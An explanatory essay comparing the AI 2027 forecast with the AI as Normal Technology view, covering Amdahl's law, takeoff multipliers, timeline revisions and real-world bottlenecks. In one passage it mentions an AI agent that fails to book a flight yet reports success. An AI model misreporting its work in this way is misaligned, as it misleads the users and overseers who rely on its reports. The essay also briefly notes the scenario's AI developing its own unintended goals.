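# What limits AI progress: the systems' own research ability or constraints in the outside world

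## What the two sides disagree about

In April 2025 two groups of researchers published long and very different forecasts of artificial intelligence. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of the best humans, within 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The other forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually, over decades.

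The two sides disagree about what holds AI progress back. Proponents of the fast view expect that automating AI research would lead, within months or a few years, to systems far beyond human ability. They think the limit is internal capability, meaning what an AI system can do by its own reasoning, coding and research. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, think the main limits are external bottlenecks, such as slow experiments, regulation and the pace at which organisations change. A better system design does not remove these bottlenecks by itself.

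### The joint statement

After people from both groups had debated one another several times, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together to write down what they agreed on. The result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where the participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

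Most of the agreement depends on a shared definition of strong AGI (artificial general intelligence). The two groups define it as AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work alone and coordinate with other AI systems at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. Their shorthand is "humans in the cloud". A system that wins mathematics prizes but cannot learn a new job over the first few months of doing it does not meet this definition.

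Both groups expect AI to be a normal technology as long as it falls short of strong AGI. They expect people whose tasks AI takes over to mostly move to other tasks, and industries to adopt AI slowly, as they come to trust it and build the infrastructure it needs. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, but not dramatically, because when AI automates one part, another part limits the overall pace. Kokotajlo and his colleagues add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last stretch takes a long time.

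Both groups agree that things would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. In their view, no laboratory could produce it by training ever larger models. It would have to develop through a feedback loop with the real world, and the speed of that loop would determine how fast it developed.

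The statement's signatories also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat human experts on essentially all the benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) that the leading companies were reporting when it was written. They disagreed about what that would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tests are poor measures of real work, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* group agrees there is a gap between test scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller.

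A common measure in this argument is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their own companies, all at 80% success. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

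AI systems can get high scores and still fail in silly ways, as Kapoor and colleagues expected. None of them would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably carry out a request like "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but does not book the wrong city, whereas an AI agent might get lost on the booking page, fail, and report success. They attribute this to the long tail of errors, the many rare situations in which a system that usually works goes wrong. The *AI 2027* group thinks developers will fix such flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

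Both groups also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all later than the dates they gave when they published the scenario. That agreement has since broken down, at least on the *AI 2027* side. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo was also among the forecasters.

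The two groups agreed more on policy than their forecasts would suggest. They wrote that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend, and that current systems should not have autonomous control over critical infrastructure. They also agreed that a secret, rapid jump in capability inside one company would be dangerous, and they stated their remaining disagreement when explaining why.

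Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic openly plan to automate their own research. That could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He called the result an intelligence explosion, which in today's terms is recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round and produces very rapid gains in capability. The *AI 2027* group expects an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some other bottleneck to stall the process, and the joint statement gives a lack of real-world data as an example.

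### Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is the part of a process that keeps the whole slow after the other parts have become fast. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the point in 1967 about machines with many processors, and the arithmetic fits any process made of steps. If a share *p* of the original time goes to work that becomes *s* times faster, and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

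$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 80 of them go to tasks that AI can do ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and the overall speedup is 100/28, or about 3.6. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the 20 days would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if AI is 10 times faster | Highest possible gain |
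|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The first row uses a real estimate from Narayanan (2026), who said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The last two rows are closer to what the fast view needs. Automating 99% of the work instead of 80% increases the overall speedup by a factor of about two and a half if AI is ten times faster, and by a factor of twenty if AI does its part almost instantly. So as the systems improve, the forecast depends more on the work they have not automated, which is also the hardest part to measure.

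In the law, that remaining share is fixed, and the two sides disagree about whether this is true of AI research. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, AI handles neatly defined problems and leaves the search for new concepts to people, who work only about twice as fast as before. In the fast one, the slow steps are still there at the start, but the fast ones gradually make them unnecessary. People still supply the creativity for a while, but AI lets them run so many experiments that they stumble on discoveries they would otherwise have had to think their way to, and synthetic data replaces data that someone would have had to collect.

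The disagreement is clearest over real-world data. Driverless cars took so long partly because developers needed field trials to gather data for the next version of the software. *Lab vs. Life* sets out the assumption, central to the normal-technology view, that many other fields will be like this. Scott Alexander gave the fast side's answer in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and argued that AI needed decades because it learns inefficiently from data. AI research can improve data efficiency. If he is right, the remaining share shrinks as AI gets better, and the ceiling in the table rises.

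The argument is sound but covers only one kind of delay. A system that learns from ten examples instead of ten thousand still needs those ten, and if each takes a year to play out, better learning does not shorten the year. Lifland allows for some of this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where he listed data bottlenecks among his reasons for expecting full coding automation somewhat later than his group's model predicted. He guessed that including them would lengthen the forecast "a bit". Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the same problem more weight. Both sides agree that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how large they are and whether AI can shrink them.

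Amdahl's law describes a single speed-up, whereas recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each round's output does the next round's work. A bottleneck inside the loop limits how quickly one round can follow another. If every new generation needed a three-month training run that could not be shortened, there could be at most four generations a year, however capable the AI researchers were. Growth could still be very fast, because each generation might be a large step. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time per round quickly approaches zero, but that growth can also be faster than exponential without doing so. A fixed delay in the loop therefore rules out the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, but not milder ones.

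### Three questions about speed

People who argue about whether AI progress will be fast are often answering different questions. The first is how fast AI research will advance, the second is how fast other science and industry will advance, from medicines to factories, and the third is how fast society will change. Social change depends on diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in habits, organisations and law that this spread requires.

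AI research has to wait for computing power and training runs, while drug development has to wait for clinical trials, which Narayanan notes often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. A hospital or a court may have to wait for a change in the law even after the technology works. Someone can consistently hold the fast view on AI research and the normal-technology view on society, and some people do. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, for instance, accepts that AI is already helping to make better models but doubts that better models will remove the barriers to their wider effects.

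*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, says that its argument for slow impact applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come from deploying AI, not from developing it. A year and a half later, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI was doing, and Narayanan objected to treating it as evidence of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that handing tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an explosion are each a further step that doesn't follow automatically from the one before.

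The fast view treats the three questions as connected. Alexander concedes in his reply for the AI Futures Project that industry faces more barriers than AI companies, especially where it must build robots and refit factories. But AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so he expects the intelligence explosion to happen there first. The resulting superintelligence would then help industry overcome its barriers, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. On this view, how slowly the outside world changes today is weak evidence of how slowly it will change later, because nothing that capable has yet tried to speed it up. The claim is therefore hard to test in advance, which is a weakness in a forecast, though the claim could still be true.

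Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation in AI research will rise gradually, without a sudden jump. He argues, however, that a continuous rise can still be very steep.

### Where each side puts the crux

Recursive self-improvement is the crux for Alexander, meaning that he would have to give up his conclusion if he changed his mind about it. In his reply, he called it the key point of disagreement and was struck that Narayanan and Kapoor treated it as something of a sideshow. They answered that it is not a crux for them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that they do not think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's technical design cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying it.

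The two sides disagree partly because "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. At the modest end, Narayanan says, a language model might propose hundreds of small changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep whatever works. He considers this a glorified version of a search that engineers have automated for years. At the ambitious end, a company would have replaced the creativity of the entire worldwide research community. Narayanan thinks a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab, but he expects the gains to come mainly in things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. *AI 2027* depends on something much closer to replacing the research community.

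Still, "not a crux" seems a little too strong. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. They seem to expect the outside limits to hold even then, and to recognize that this is where they are most likely to be wrong.

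## AI 2027 and the case that research ability sets the pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December. In *Takeoff Forecast*, one of the supplements explaining the reasoning behind the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate the length of takeoff, the period between AI that codes better than any human and AI that does every kind of mental work better. Their median is about a year.

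They were still working on the takeoff model shortly before publication and used it mostly as a sanity check. The model explains why they find the story's pace plausible, but not all the dates came from it. They also don't expect the story to come true in detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the scenario, because any specific guess about them is unlikely to be right.

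### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff model has four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which codes as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times as fast. Using 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. People still decide which experiments to run at this stage. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole research job as well as the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is about twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one. The fourth is artificial superintelligence, which has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

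Kokotajlo and Lifland give each milestone a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with the AI's help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. The multiplier covers only algorithms and data, not the gains from training on more chips, so the overall speed-up in AI capabilities is smaller.

AI 2027 then estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no extra computing power. Dividing this time by the multiplier gives the calendar time.

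| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

Take the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. People working alone would need about four years to close it. At a multiplier of 5 those four years shrink to about ten months, and at 25 they shrink to two. The answer lies in between, because the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 along the way. If it climbs exponentially with progress, a gap of *H* human-only years takes

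$$T = H \cdot \frac{\frac{1}{m_1}-\frac{1}{m_2}}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

years, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the multipliers at the start and the end. With *H* = 4, *m*₁ = 5 and *m*₂ = 25, this comes to 0.4 years, or nearly five months. The authors' simulation gives a median of 0.3 years. It is a little shorter because they also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case there is no gap to close.

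The same formula reproduces the other two calendar times in the table. In total, the model fits about 118 years of human research into roughly a year, almost entirely because the multiplier rises. If the multiplier stayed at 5 throughout, the same research would take almost 24 years.

The human-only times grow so quickly because AI 2027 projects diminishing returns to research. It assumes that building an AI as good as the company's median researcher takes about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 rate, and that matching the best researcher takes 5 more, which increases the stock of research by half, from 10 to 15. The next milestone is twice as far away, so the stock has to grow by half twice more, from 15 to about 34, which takes the 19 years.

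### Where the multipliers come from

AI 2027 estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean. The multiplier of 5 comes from guesses about how much faster coding would reduce these delays. A company could use all its chips on its best project for a while, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruin a run, and test more things at once. The guesses multiply to 5.8, after a slight reduction because copies of one AI share blind spots. AI 2027 settles on 5 and calls it "just a guess".

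For the superhuman AI researcher, the same method gave a multiplier of 417. The authors thought this was too high and relied instead on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. They found this agreement surprising, but it is less so because both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one. That factor comes from a survey of eight current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff whom the authors knew.

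The later multipliers extrapolate from the survey to abilities beyond any human's. The respondents' median guess was that research would go 3.25 times faster if everyone had the research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) of the company's best researcher instead of its median one. Two more jumps of that size make research about ten times faster, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The jump to 2,000 is a rougher extrapolation of the same kind. Nobody has observed a researcher at either level, and the authors acknowledge how much they rely on intuition.

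Whether AI research keeps speeding up also depends on a quantity that Kokotajlo and Lifland call *r*. Each time the total stock of research doubles, the value of the AI's research labour doubles *r* times. If *r* is above 1, each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland infer a median of about 4. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier takeoff model, used 2 in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. He mainly measured how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match older systems. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this leaves out abilities that older methods could never have reached, just as no amount of study would let the chess champion Magnus Carlsen beat the best chess programs. Their argument supports a higher value than Davidson's, but it doesn't show that the value is about 4.

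### What the authors argue for and what they assume

AI 2027 holds computing power fixed during the takeoff. This makes the forecast takeoff slower, since a real company would keep adding chips. AI 2027 also argues that AI research will be among the first jobs automated, because AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it and the data to train on, and because the work is mostly mental. It discusses the need for human-collected data more briefly, and predicts that synthetic data will ease that bottleneck.

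Physical limits come later in the story. Once superintelligence exists, the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of falling behind the other, set up special economic zones where AI can build a robot economy without the usual red tape, and car factories switch to making robots. The takeoff model tracks software on a fixed supply of chips and doesn't cover this stage, so the story's friendly regulators and quick factory conversions don't come from the model's calculations.

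The argument depends most on the assumption that skill at AI research transfers to everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a system extremely good at AI research "won't have to be that much more capable" to master all other fields. In their model, the step from superintelligent researcher to general superintelligence takes about two months, and learning fields such as medicine, law and management takes up only part of that time. Two months is too short to run a clinical trial or grow a season of crops, so the AI would have to learn these fields almost entirely from existing data and simulation.

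Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers this link the crux. He points out that evidence of AI research speeding up gives no indication of whether the resulting systems could become expert in fields where someone must first gather the data. He finds a bottleneck there plausible but is undecided.

### A bet against Amdahl's law

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes the blog Second Thoughts, called *AI 2027* a bet against Amdahl's law. He argues that the parts of research that AI fails to speed up will hold back the rest. He still takes the scenario seriously, and Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes it as the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise.

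The multipliers in AI 2027 are demanding. If the list of tasks stays the same, a multiplier of 250 is possible only if everything AI does not speed up currently takes no more than one working day a year, and a multiplier of 2,000 only if it takes no more than one working hour a year.

One reply relies on how AI 2027 defines its milestones. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only when it does every part of the job at least as well as the best people, so it reaches the milestone only when its weakest skill is that good. After that, no task has to wait for a human.

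This works for human labour, but largely by moving the problem to an earlier date. Suppose AI becomes excellent at coding and mathematics but stays poor at judging which results matter. It then won't reach the milestone until its judgement improves, and the dispute is over whether four human-only years is the right estimate for the first gap. AI 2027 does give a 30% chance that closing the gap is a scientific problem and not just an engineering one, and estimates that people would then need about 5 years, with a range of 2 to 15. But its model also has the multiplier rising smoothly as AI crosses the gap. If one missing skill meant that people were still needed until the end, the multiplier would stay nearer 5, and five years of human research would take a year.

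The definition also doesn't account for delays unrelated to labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude time spent waiting for experiments when they measure how fast the AI completes tasks, so the multiplier has to account for all such waiting. Newman's objection then becomes a question of whether multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 are too high.

AI 2027's supplement gives a better answer, which is that AI can improve the choice of experiments as well as the speed of the work. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it, then by Amdahl's law the work can go at most twice as fast. But if AI picks experiments that are ten times as valuable, progress is ten times as fast even though each experiment takes as long as before.

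The argument correctly shows that a slow step does not set a strict ceiling on research. How much this matters in practice depends on how far AI could surpass the best humans at choosing experiments. AI 2027 argues that there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement, mainly on the grounds that returns show no sign of levelling off among the best human researchers. That is a reason not to assume a low ceiling, but it is weak evidence for a very high one.

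The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, has since moved some way towards Newman's view on the fastest cases. In August 2026 it began accounting for the time needed to train a new system before its improvements take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of that update, also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays, which must each finish before the next step can start, would stretch the takeoff to at least six months, though six months would still be extraordinarily fast.

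### How the dates have moved

The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year when they published, and their medians were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives the medians of the three forecasts for the superhuman coder at the time as 2028, 2030 and 2033. Lifland, whose median was 2030, changed his model in May 2025 in response to feedback. This lengthened his timelines noticeably, but not greatly, according to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). By the joint statement in November 2025, the authors' medians for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035.

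A month later the group replaced its models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path into automating coding, automating research taste, and the intelligence explosion that might follow. It puts full coding automation three to five years later than before, and its median for a superhuman coder is 2032 rather than 2027 or 2028. The dates changed less because of new evidence than because the group found it had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. This moves the forecast toward the normal-technology view, since it means that partial automation helps less than the group had thought.

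The new model also made a fast takeoff less certain. A fast takeoff usually requires AI's research taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations it doesn't, and the acceleration fades until more computing power arrives. Lifland put the chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence in under a year at 30%, and in under three years at 60%. In *AI 2027* this takes nine months, which is faster than he thought likely.

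In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events since its publication. On the measures they could check, AI progress had averaged about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. Company revenue was close to the forecast or ahead of it, but Second Thoughts noted that, on the authors' own estimate, the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is easier to measure, but the shortfall in the research speed-up was the more serious miss because that speed-up drives the scenario. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

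AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the change came from new evidence. The time horizons of AI coding systems were growing faster than the two had expected, doubling about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon he thought full coding automation would require from three years to one.

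The August update shortened the forecasts slightly and added a new method based on labour uplift in coding, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028. Methods based on time horizons and revenue gave similar dates. The update acknowledges that subconscious bias may have affected the choice of inputs.

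The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, he and all his co-authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the full model's median was February 2027 when they included only simulations that matched the 1.7 figure.

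Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They took this mainly as a reason to shorten their timelines, but it is also a reason to trust the model less. They looked for what had gone wrong with the forecast and reached no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but thought the group had shortened theirs too much. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

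### What would follow if the model is right

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that AI capabilities would improve gradually until coding was fully automated, and then very steeply. Assuming a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The late end of that range covers cases in which better software alone is not enough to reach superintelligence.

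The economy would lag behind and then catch up quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected superhuman AI to have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution. One forecasting method they give some weight to extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The leading companies earned about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that growth had levelled off in every earlier industry that grew this fast, but thought AI might be an exception because in principle it can do everything.

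In the scenario, a government that first took notice when AI could do all the coding would have nine months to respond before superintelligence, less than one annual budget cycle. Because institutions would have so little time, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally followed by an international agreement.

Larsen and Dean (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, propose a way to gain time in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want AI companies to disclose how they use their computing power, subject to independent audits, and to move most of it away from making AI more capable. They estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough by itself, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. The proposal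 relies on an external constraint, since it can slow automated researchers only if they still need computing power to make progress.

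## AI as Normal Technology and the case that outside limits set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside limits to slow AI's effects on society even if nobody orders a slowdown. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. They describe a chain of causes from a new AI method to a changed economy, without giving a dated scenario. They expect the whole chain to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit.

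### Four stages and their speed limits

In the first stage, new methods such as large language models give AI new abilities. In the second, companies build products on them, such as coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. In the third stage, early adoption, individuals learn what the products are good for. In the last stage, adaptation, organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of the technology. Narayanan used software to illustrate all four stages in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, and in slides for a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

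| Stage | Example in software | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas; hardware and money run short |
| Products | Coding agents | Tests miss errors that appear in real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People change their habits slowly |
| Adaptation | Each person or team has its own software | Organisations, regulators and lawmakers have to change together |

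In the last example, Narayanan speculates that if agents could write huge, reliable programs cheaply, it would make less sense for billions of people to share one product, and customers might no longer need software companies. He thinks this stage has barely begun, even though programmers took up AI earlier than most.

Narayanan and Kapoor are least sure of the limit on new methods. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this may now be true of AI, so publishing more papers would not necessarily speed up progress. But a company with automated researchers could assign some of them to unfashionable ideas.

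Products take time because a method that works in tests can fail in use. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. In old records that input revealed the diagnosis, but a useful warning has to come before the prescription. The case shows that internal tests can mislead. It is weaker evidence that only slow real-world use could have exposed the problem, since a careful reviewer, human or AI, might have spotted the faulty input in a list of them.

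Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate slow early adoption with the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering. Nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. A better design removed a choice that users had been slow to learn, so this limit is not entirely external.

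Adaptation is harder to speed up in this way. For example, nobody can modernise air traffic control alone, and it still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the cost of not replacing it is enormous and well known.

### Why a better design would not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of these limits would remain even if a company automated its own research and its systems kept improving. One reason is their view, recorded by Kapoor and colleagues, that strong AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment. For example, a model that could in principle manage a hospital ward might be able to do the job in some hospitals but not others, depending on its access to patient records, how much of the ward's routine staff have written down, what the law lets it decide, and whether the nurses act on its advice.

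The environment also changes as AI improves. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines cannot yet do, including kinds of work that do not exist today. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the goal of automating all valuable work keeps moving away. Their conclusion holds only while people switch to new tasks faster than AI does. The joint statement acknowledges that strong AGI would, by definition, be better at switching than people.

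"AI as Normal Technology" next argues that a system becomes good at real work through a feedback loop with the world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of driverless cars had to gather data in field trials, and a similar loop took over two decades because safety limited how much they could expand the trials from one round to the next.

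A simple calculation shows why such a loop is hard to shorten. Suppose a developer starts with *N*₀ cars, needs a year's experience from *N* cars to make the system reliable, and can multiply the fleet by at most *g* in each round. The number of rounds is at least

$$\frac{\ln(N/N_0)}{\ln g}$$

A developer that triples its fleet every year needs nine years to go from 100 cars to a million. If the system learned ten times as efficiently, it would need only 100,000 cars, but reaching that number would still take seven years. The first 100 cars would be enough only if efficiency improved ten-thousandfold. Expanding the fleet by more each year would help more, but the developer needs permission to do that.

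Much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to need a separate feedback loop in each sector and, for complex tasks, perhaps in each organisation. They also expect privacy concerns to limit how much one organisation can learn from another. New knowledge in medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and they think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

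The argument is most convincing for experiments, because reasoning alone cannot supply the result of a trial that nobody has run. It is less convincing for unwritten knowledge. A new employee usually learns how an office works within months, and strong AGI would by definition learn at least as well. If thousands of copies started in thousands of offices, they could all learn at the same time. The delay would then depend mainly on whether organisations gave the copies access and let them share what they learned.

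In the keynote, Narayanan argues that people often conflate four achievements, none of which implies any of the others: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He accepts that AGI already exists in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better, as people gradually deal with regulation and other obstacles. No single laboratory advance would bring about that transformation all at once. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize an earlier piece in similar terms, writing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

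### Forecasting, persuasion and the value of tools

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could do every job far better than any person, which would give slow institutions strong reasons to adopt it. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can do vastly more because they have better knowledge and tools. A visitor from the ancient past would find them superintelligent. AI is one more tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people working with AI.

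Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many tasks have a high irreducible error, which remains however skilled the forecaster is because the events are partly random. Narayanan's example is the weather, which chaos makes impossible to predict precisely a year ahead. Chess has no such randomness and rewards fast calculation, so machines far outperform people. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess.

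"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, turns this argument into two predictions. AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It also will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests. The essay criticises an evaluation that measured whether AI could persuade people to believe a claim or give up a £20 bonus to charity, because the participants had little or nothing to lose. Proof that AI can change people's opinions would therefore not count against the second prediction.

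Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. He argues that in 1980 people would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with better ways of combining forecasts later outperformed individuals. Alexander compares assuming that forecasting can improve no further to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. He concedes in a footnote that the limits of forecasting are so poorly understood that they could lie exactly at the present level.

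Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had themselves argued that better methods improve human performance, and had never claimed it was fixed. They expect AI-enabled research to improve it further. They claim that forecasting requires little computation, so trained teams with simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data, and AI gains no decisive advantage from its speed.

The history of forecasting fits both accounts. People have repeatedly underestimated how accurate forecasts could get, which is a reason to doubt that today's teams have reached the limit. But every advance Alexander lists came from people using better methods, so none shows that AI alone would forecast better than those teams.

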